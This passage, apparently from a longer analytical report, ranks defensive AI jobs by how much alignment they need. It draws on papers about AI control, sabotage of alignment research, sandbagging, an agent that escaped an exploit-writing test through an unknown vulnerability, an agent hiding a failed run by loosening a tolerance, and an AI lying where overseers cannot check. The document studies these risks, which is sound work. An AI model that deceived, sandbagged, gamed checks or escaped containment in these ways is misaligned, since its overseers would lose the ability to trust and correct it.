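A sudden wave of attacks has a similar effect on the threshold rule. If one event in 1,000 is hostile instead of one in 10,000, the chance that a flagged event is hostile rises from 0.98% to 9%. An AI that can only lock an account or do nothing should then lock the flagged account, since 9% is above the 4.8% threshold in the table. A rule written in quieter times never to lock an account on one flag would be wrong during the wave. A rule to lock an account when the chance of hostility exceeds 4.8% would still be right, but only if the AI noticed the wave and revised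 its estimate. An AI that revised too readily would lock staff out over a rumour.

Fast-moving threats make it harder to pass difficult cases to people. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 10,098 flagged events would need about 840 hours. A second independent test would reduce this to about 200 events, or about 17 hours of review. That is manageable for fraud claims, where a day's delay does little harm, but too slow against an intruder who can copy a database in ten minutes.

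For such cases, people could let the AI take only measures that lapse unless somebody renews them, such as a 15-minute lock. This limits the damage from its mistakes without requiring it to share its overseers' values closely. But even a brief lock can harm a patient, and no list of exceptions will cover every such case. Within these limits, the AI still has to decide whom to lock out, and its overseers will learn its priorities only afterwards.

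As with checking, an AI that writes exploits for a government may be the easier case, because people have already chosen the target. An AI that picks targets during a battle faces at least as many of these decisions as a network defender. A job therefore depends less on the AI's own values when people can make more of the judgments before it acts or review them before the harm is done. Live defence leaves little time for either.

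## Ranking defensive jobs by the alignment they need

The amount a defensive job leaves to the AI's values ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, so it is useful to ask how much alignment each job needs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal reason for taking jobs one at a time. It models a person deciding whether to hand decisions to an agent, such as an AI. Whether the person should do so depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the person's, and its reach, meaning the options it has.

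They prove that a person should be willing to let an agent make every possible decision only if the person would come to share the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and wants. This condition is close to perfect alignment. For one kind of decision, better information can outweigh worse values. Suppose a financial adviser charges 1% a year more than the work is worth but earns the client an extra 3%. The client is about 2% ahead, but would be unwise to let the adviser choose their surgeon too.

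An AI with more options can solve problems that people can't, but it can also get into situations that people would never have faced, such as high-stakes negotiations run by machines. The proofs assume that both sides consistently maximise expected utility, which real AI models may not do. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if handing over everything takes near-perfect alignment even with such consistent agents, it will be harder with opaque ones.

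### Six questions

The earlier evidence about checks, access, reliance and the rest comes down to six questions that people can ask about any job:

1. Can people check the output before it takes effect?
2. Can people undo the harm if the job goes wrong?
3. How much access does the job need?
4. How far do others rely on it?
5. How hard will adversaries work to make it fail?
6. How much judgement about threats does it involve?

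In the formula for the tolerable failure rate, a check reduces the share of bad outputs that do harm. The harm itself, H, depends mostly on how easily mistakes can be undone, how much access the AI has and how heavily people rely on it. Adversaries raise p, the chance of failure, and make a clean test record weaker evidence that p is low. The judgement a job requires determines what sort of alignment it needs, since an AI that only carries out precise orders needs little beyond a willingness to obey them.

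In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, raises two of the same questions about managing scientific computers. DeBardeleben argues that the trust people claim for a system has to scale with what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An assistant that can only read and summarise logs needs little trust, but an agent that can change a physics simulation and resubmit it needs much more. Such an agent could make a failing run finish by loosening a tolerance, which would hide the failure the scientists needed to see.

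### Ten jobs, if the worry is error

The table shows scores for ten jobs on the six questions, from 0 (little cause for concern) to 3 (a great deal). The scores are rough judgements for an AI that is trying to do the job but makes mistakes.

| Job | Check | Undo | Access | Reliance | Adversaries | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing air cleaning and protective equipment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Anyone can measure how many particles get through |
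| Machine-checked proofs for software | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | People read the specification and a program checks the proof |
| Vaccine design | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Trials come first, but nobody can take back an injection |
| Flaw finding with human-reviewed patches | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reviewers see the patches but not the flaws the AI missed |
| Automated alignment research | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | People can repeat an experiment more easily than they can judge what it implies |
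| Alerts, with humans deciding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Staff can judge each alert but not the attacks that raised none |
| Watching other AIs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Developers run riskier models because the monitor is there |
| Strategic advice that people defer to | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Leaders act on conclusions they cannot check |
| Missile interception | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | There are seconds to decide and a launch is final |
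| Automatic response across many networks | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | It changes thousands of machines before anyone looks |

The jobs appear in order of their total scores, from 2 for air cleaning to 17 for automatic response. A gap of one or two points means little, but the gap between air cleaning and missile interception is hard to dismiss. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. The crew was doing a defensive job and, by Iran's account, meant no harm to the passengers.

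The score for checking alignment research is probably the most open to dispute. Four researchers at UK AISI would put it higher (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*). They imagine AI agents producing the evidence on whether the next, more capable model is safe, and assume that the agents are not plotting anything. They argue that even such agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, which could lead people to deploy a dangerous model.

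Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement of them is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these hard tasks, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer about the danger from the results.

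Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes here to be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will also be errors a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

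Combining the evidence is another hard task. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If there is instead a 5% chance that a shared assumption makes all five miss it, the chance is at least 5%, over 150 times as high, even though each study's own error rate is still 20%. Agents that share a model and its training data are likely to share assumptions. In most sciences later work would expose such an error, but here people might discover it only after deploying the model.

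Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. The exception is conceptual research, where the only test is to think hard about it, as in philosophy. Developers could automate the experimental work first and use huge amounts of it to improve their methods of judging the rest. That order seems sensible, but someone must still decide what each experiment means for a more capable model. The score of 2 is a compromise between the two views. Raising it to 3 would tie alignment research with alerts and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

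### The same jobs, if the AI is disloyal

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a misaligned AI can become "not just a neutral tool failure but an active liability." It suggests that a system might count as aligned enough for use if extensive testing showed that it broke none of a set of constraints. That threshold is reasonable for an AI that makes mistakes, but a disloyal AI that recognised the tests could easily meet it.

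Disloyalty changes the answers to two of the six questions. The check now has to catch sabotage. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work, where catching deliberate attempts to make the company fail takes a higher standard than catching slips or attempts to win a good performance review. Scientific review has hardly ever had to meet that higher standard. The question about adversaries changes too, because the AI is now an adversary itself, and the answer depends on how much it would gain by doing the job badly.

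| Job | Check, error → disloyalty | Adversaries, error → disloyalty | Total for error | Total for disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air cleaning and protective equipment | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Machine-checked proofs | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Vaccine design | 1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Flaw finding, patches reviewed | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Automated alignment research | 2 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 12 | 15 |
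| Alerts, with humans deciding | 2 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Watching other AIs | 2 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Strategic advice | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 15 | 16 |
| Missile interception | 3 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 16 | 14 |
| Automatic response | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 17 | 17 |

Alignment research moves up most, from the sixth most demanding job to joint third. Few outsiders would bother to attack it, but a disloyal AI would gain more from sabotaging it than from almost anything else, since a flawed training method could pass the AI's disloyalty on to later models. The AI could also sandbag, or deliberately hold back good work, and even a reviewer who reliably rejects bad research can't see the research an AI chose not to do.

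Missile interception drops from second to fifth. Error is the main danger there, because attackers design missiles to fool the system and the crew has no time to think. An AI with aims of its own might have little reason to let a missile hit a city, particularly while it depended on people for electricity and chips. The job still scores 14, because interceptors can destroy aircraft and control over them would let an AI make powerful threats.

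Vaccine design gains three points but stays third from the bottom. A disloyal AI might design a vaccine that works against the trial strain but fails against another strain the AI expects to spread. Doctors could catch this by testing against many strains, which is more than they would do to catch ordinary mistakes but well within their power. Carlsmith likewise worries less about judging AI's work in fields such as forecasting, cybersecurity and hardware for monitoring chips than in conceptual alignment research, and notes that sabotage is harder to get away with where people can judge the work well. Automatic response ranks highest here because people may be able to judge a response well, but only after it has happened.

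### How far the order depends on the weights

The totals weight every question equally, and there is no strong reason to think equal weights are right. But air cleaning and protective equipment rank lowest under any weights, because they score no higher than any other job on any question, whether about error or disloyalty.

The division between the four lowest jobs and the other six is also fairly secure. In the ranking for error, none of the lowest four rises above any of the other six unless one question counts more than four times as much as each of the others. The division is weaker in the ranking for disloyalty, where flaw finding overtakes missile interception once the AI's own motive counts more than two and a half times as much as each other question. Someone who thinks sabotage by a scheming AI is the whole problem could reasonably give motive that much weight.

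The order within the top six changes easily with the weights. If undoing harm counted three times as much as anything else, missile interception would lead the ranking for error with 22 points, and automatic response and strategic advice would tie at 21. Giving access the most weight would move strategic advice well down the list, because an adviser only needs to read documents and talk.

Adding up scores also understates what a very good check can do. The formula multiplies the harm by the share of bad outputs the check misses, so a check that catches 99.9% of them cuts an expected harm of 10,000 to 10. A benefit of 10 would then justify the job however likely the AI is to misbehave. An AI that writes machine-checked proofs from a specification people have read carefully may therefore need even less alignment than its total score suggests, even if many people depend on the software.

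Redesigning a job can matter more than reweighting the questions. Suppose a firm limits its automatic responder to disconnecting ten machines a minute and makes each disconnection lapse after 15 minutes. The score for access might then fall from 3 to 1 and the score for undoing from 2 to 1, giving a total of 14, the same as for watching other AIs. A firm therefore can't tell from the table whether to trust its AI to respond to intrusions, because the answer depends on how the job is designed, even when its name and purpose stay the same.

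### An exploit in a sealed test and a hospital's guard

To judge whether defence needs weaker alignment than offence, we have to ask the same questions about an offence-capable job. One example is an AI that writes an exploit inside an isolated test, for people to review. The reviewers can run the exploit on a spare machine to see whether it works, and throw it away if anything looks wrong. The AI needs only a copy of the target program. Nobody's safety depends on the result, outsiders cannot interfere, and people have already chosen the target.

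Another example is a defender that can shut down a hospital's networks when it detects an attack. It acts before anyone can check, and reconnecting the computers may not undo the harm to a patient. Attackers write some of the text the AI reads, and doctors have come to count on the system. The defender also has to judge whether unusual activity at night comes from an intruder or a new scanner.

The defender needs much stronger alignment than the exploit writer, as long as the exploit writer's isolation is reliable. Suppose each job has a benefit of 10 and each AI could do 10,000 units of harm if it misbehaved on an open network. The defender works on such a network, so the highest acceptable chance that it misbehaves is 0.1%. If the exploit writer's isolation would fail 1% of the time against an AI that tried to get out, the expected harm from its misbehaviour is 100, and the highest acceptable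 chance is 10%, a hundred times the defender's.

That depends heavily on the 1% failure rate for isolation. If isolation failed half the time, the exploit writer's expected harm would be 5,000 and its limit 0.2%, nearly as strict as the defender's. Isolation failure is already a concern for the strongest models. The attack on Hugging Face in July began inside ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of how well models write exploits. DeBardeleben recounts that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

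DeBardeleben objects to saying that this agent "went rogue". On the available evidence, it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set after its containment failed. That is a failure of value alignment in Pachocki's sense, since an AI with better judgement would have stopped at the edge of the test. So an exploit writer built on a skilled model needs either very good isolation or a good deal of alignment, and a lab that isn't sure of the isolation should require both. Reviewers have to read the exploit as well as run it, because the code could also do something they hadn't asked for.

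Offence-capable work can easily need stronger alignment than defensive work. An AI that launches exploits against live targets would need at least as much alignment as the automatic responder, and far more than one that designs face masks.

### Harder tasks and richer feedback

*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 essay, approaches the question through training rather than harm. It defines high impact tasks as powerful, transformative tasks that reduce the overall risk from AI, and its examples are mostly protective. They include quickly and cheaply securing a system against any attacker, predicting the long-term consequences of political decisions, and synthesising vaccines that spread from person to person as a defence against bioweapons. The most extreme examples are self-replicating nanotechnology and running much of the economy and the military through robots and drones.

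The essay measures difficulty by how large and complex the training feedback must be for an AI to do such a task as people intend. For easy tasks, careful human ratings may be enough. Harder ones may need feedback that other AIs help to produce, and the hardest may need feedback on the model's internal activity, to detect deception that doesn't show in its behaviour. Developers can align very capable protectors with fairly simple methods if the required feedback grows slowly as tasks get harder, but if it grows steeply, each increase in difficulty requires much larger and more complex feedback than the last.

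An example in the essay shows why the requirement would rise. An AI called Helper has learned in training that false answers get poor ratings, and it is scrupulously accurate on anything people can check. A user then asks whether an economic policy that human experts can't analyse will raise the budget deficit. The true answer is yes, but the overseer would like to hear no, and nobody can catch the lie for years. Helper answers no, because human ratings taught it to be truthful only where people could check.

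Helper is working as a strategic adviser, and the example supports ranking that job near the top. But the essay goes further and treats the difficulty of a task and the complexity of the feedback as a single scale. The researcher Stephen McAleese had suggested plotting them separately. The essay rejects this mainly because people's views on the two go together. Those who expect alignment to be hard also worry more about other people's dangerous AIs, so they think humanity needs more powerful protection.

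That describes people's opinions, not the tasks. McAleese's version seems better for choosing jobs. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, yet people needed to trust Claude very little once independent programs had checked the proof that Alpöge released in November. Disconnecting a hospital's computer takes a single command, but deciding when to do it can require a lot of alignment. A harder job needs more alignment mainly when its difficulty leaves people unable to judge the result.

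Defensive jobs that share a name can need very different levels of alignment. A company can give an ordinary vaccine to a few dozen volunteers, then to thousands, and stop if something goes wrong. A vaccine that spreads by itself would reach people who never agreed to take it, and nobody could halt it. Designing a transmissible vaccine therefore ranks with missile interception rather than with air filters.

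### What full deference takes

The defensive job that needs the strongest alignment is handling the whole problem, which includes building successor AIs, dealing with outside threats and deciding strategy. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, considers what would happen if people had to hand virtually all of this work to AIs. Greenblatt thinks developers may have little choice once AIs are very capable, because slower humans would hold up the work and control methods would stop working, but would much rather spend any extra time on safety than defer in a hurry.

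The essay requires far more of the AIs than not plotting against people. They would have to work in people's interests on enormous, open-ended and confusing tasks whose results nobody could check. They would need what Greenblatt calls wisdom, or good judgement even in fields where people rarely find out whether they were right. They would also have to stay open to correction and shutdown by a legitimate group of people. The essay suggests aiming for a situation as acceptable as one where a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers did the work.

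The AIs would have to stay aligned throughout the work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a human, for months. At that speed, each copy would do more than 12 years of human work in three months, and few outsiders could follow it. The copies could develop shared delusions or stop responding to evidence, as isolated groups of people sometimes do, and each might still believe it was serving its overseers.

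Greenblatt thinks AIs don't need to start out perfect, because ones that start out good enough could improve the next generation. This "Basin of Good Deference" is more a hope than a finding, and Greenblatt says it is unclear how hard it would be to reach. If the AIs do start out good enough, Greenblatt puts the chance that they would manage the risks at perhaps over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside threats. But that estimate assumes the good start, which is the hardest part. Greenblatt mostly sets aside scheming and other reasons tests might mislead, but still expects testing to be difficult, because developers would have to use tasks they can check to predict how AIs will behave on tasks they can't.

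Two of Greenblatt's suggestions also apply to jobs lower in the ranking. First, developers can defer to AIs on some tasks while keeping control of others. For example, if AIs were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices for a while. Second, developers should defer to the weakest AIs that can do the work, because less capable models are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee. A hospital could follow the second suggestion by using a cheap, narrow model to sort alerts, even if a frontier model would sort them slightly better.

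### Whether the safest jobs protect least

One objection to giving AI only the jobs at the bottom of the ranking is that those jobs might not protect people very much. The tasks that could stop a hostile AI tend to involve speed, wide access and freedom to act, which push a job up the ranking.

In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers a common objection to worrying about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is that good AGIs will stop the bad ones. He replies that there may be a period when no good ones exist, if nobody has solved the problem of steering an AGI's motives. Out-of-control AGIs would also have advantages over good ones, because they could steal resources, lie, manipulate institutions and start wars or pandemics, and they wouldn't have to get people with conflicting aims to agree on anything.

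*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the law might also prevent a defensive AI from stopping a hostile one. A defensive AI that follows its controllers' intentions has to operate within the law, because they are liable for what it does. If it broke the law, the public backlash could grow with its power, and in the extreme case it might have to take over the world to keep operating. If people released an AI from these limits so that it could fight on equal terms, it would need to be extremely well aligned.

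Carlsmith doubts that saving the world has to depend on a single dramatic "pivotal act". Protection could come from a very large number of separate improvements by many people and AIs, none of them decisive, which Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Many of the jobs on Carlsmith's list, such as verifying code and improving protective equipment, are among those that need the least alignment.

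How much defensive work reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how it is spread across the possible routes. Suppose a hostile AI has five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of success, and can try them all. The chance that at least one works is about 41%. Cutting two of the routes to 1% lowers that chance to about 29%, while halving all five lowers it to about 23%. Modest improvements on every route help more in this example than large improvements on a few, because the AI can still use the routes that were not improved.

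The jobs that need little alignment don't defend against every kind of attack. Air filters and vaccines work against pandemics, and proofs and patches prevent many software break-ins, but the low-alignment jobs do little about an AI that lies to a government or bribes an official. Detecting persuasion requires judging what counts as manipulation, and a system that did this for a whole population would have enough influence to need a lot of trust. So Carlsmith's reply is strong for biology, fairly strong for software, and weakest for attacks on people's beliefs.

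Byrnes's argument applies less to the undemanding jobs, because it is about AIs that have to outfight other AIs. A filter doesn't need to deceive anyone or win agreement in the middle of a crisis, so passive defences like this avoid most of the asymmetry Byrnes describes. Byrnes favours them, and wants people both to make humanity less vulnerable to pandemics and to avoid building out-of-control AGIs. Byrnes also supports limiting an AI's access as an extra layer of protection, but doubts that it solves the hardest problems.

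The larger difficulty is that physical defences take time to deploy. An AI might design a better filter in an afternoon, but somebody then has to manufacture millions of them and fit them in schools and hospitals. If a dangerous AI is two years away, that may be feasible for some buildings but not for most. The automatic responder can start work the day a firm installs it. People who expect very little time will therefore place more value on the jobs that need stronger alignment, but they will also have had the least time to learn whether their AIs are aligned enough to do them.

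Progress on the defensive jobs that need little alignment weakens the case for giving AI the dangerous ones. Suppose an automatic intrusion responder provides 10 units of benefit and could do 10,000 units of harm, so its tolerable failure rate is 0.1%. If verified software and quick patching prevent four in five of the intrusions it would have handled, its benefit falls to about 2 units and its tolerable failure rate to 0.02%. A firm that does the safe work first should therefore ask for stronger evidence of alignment before installing the responder.
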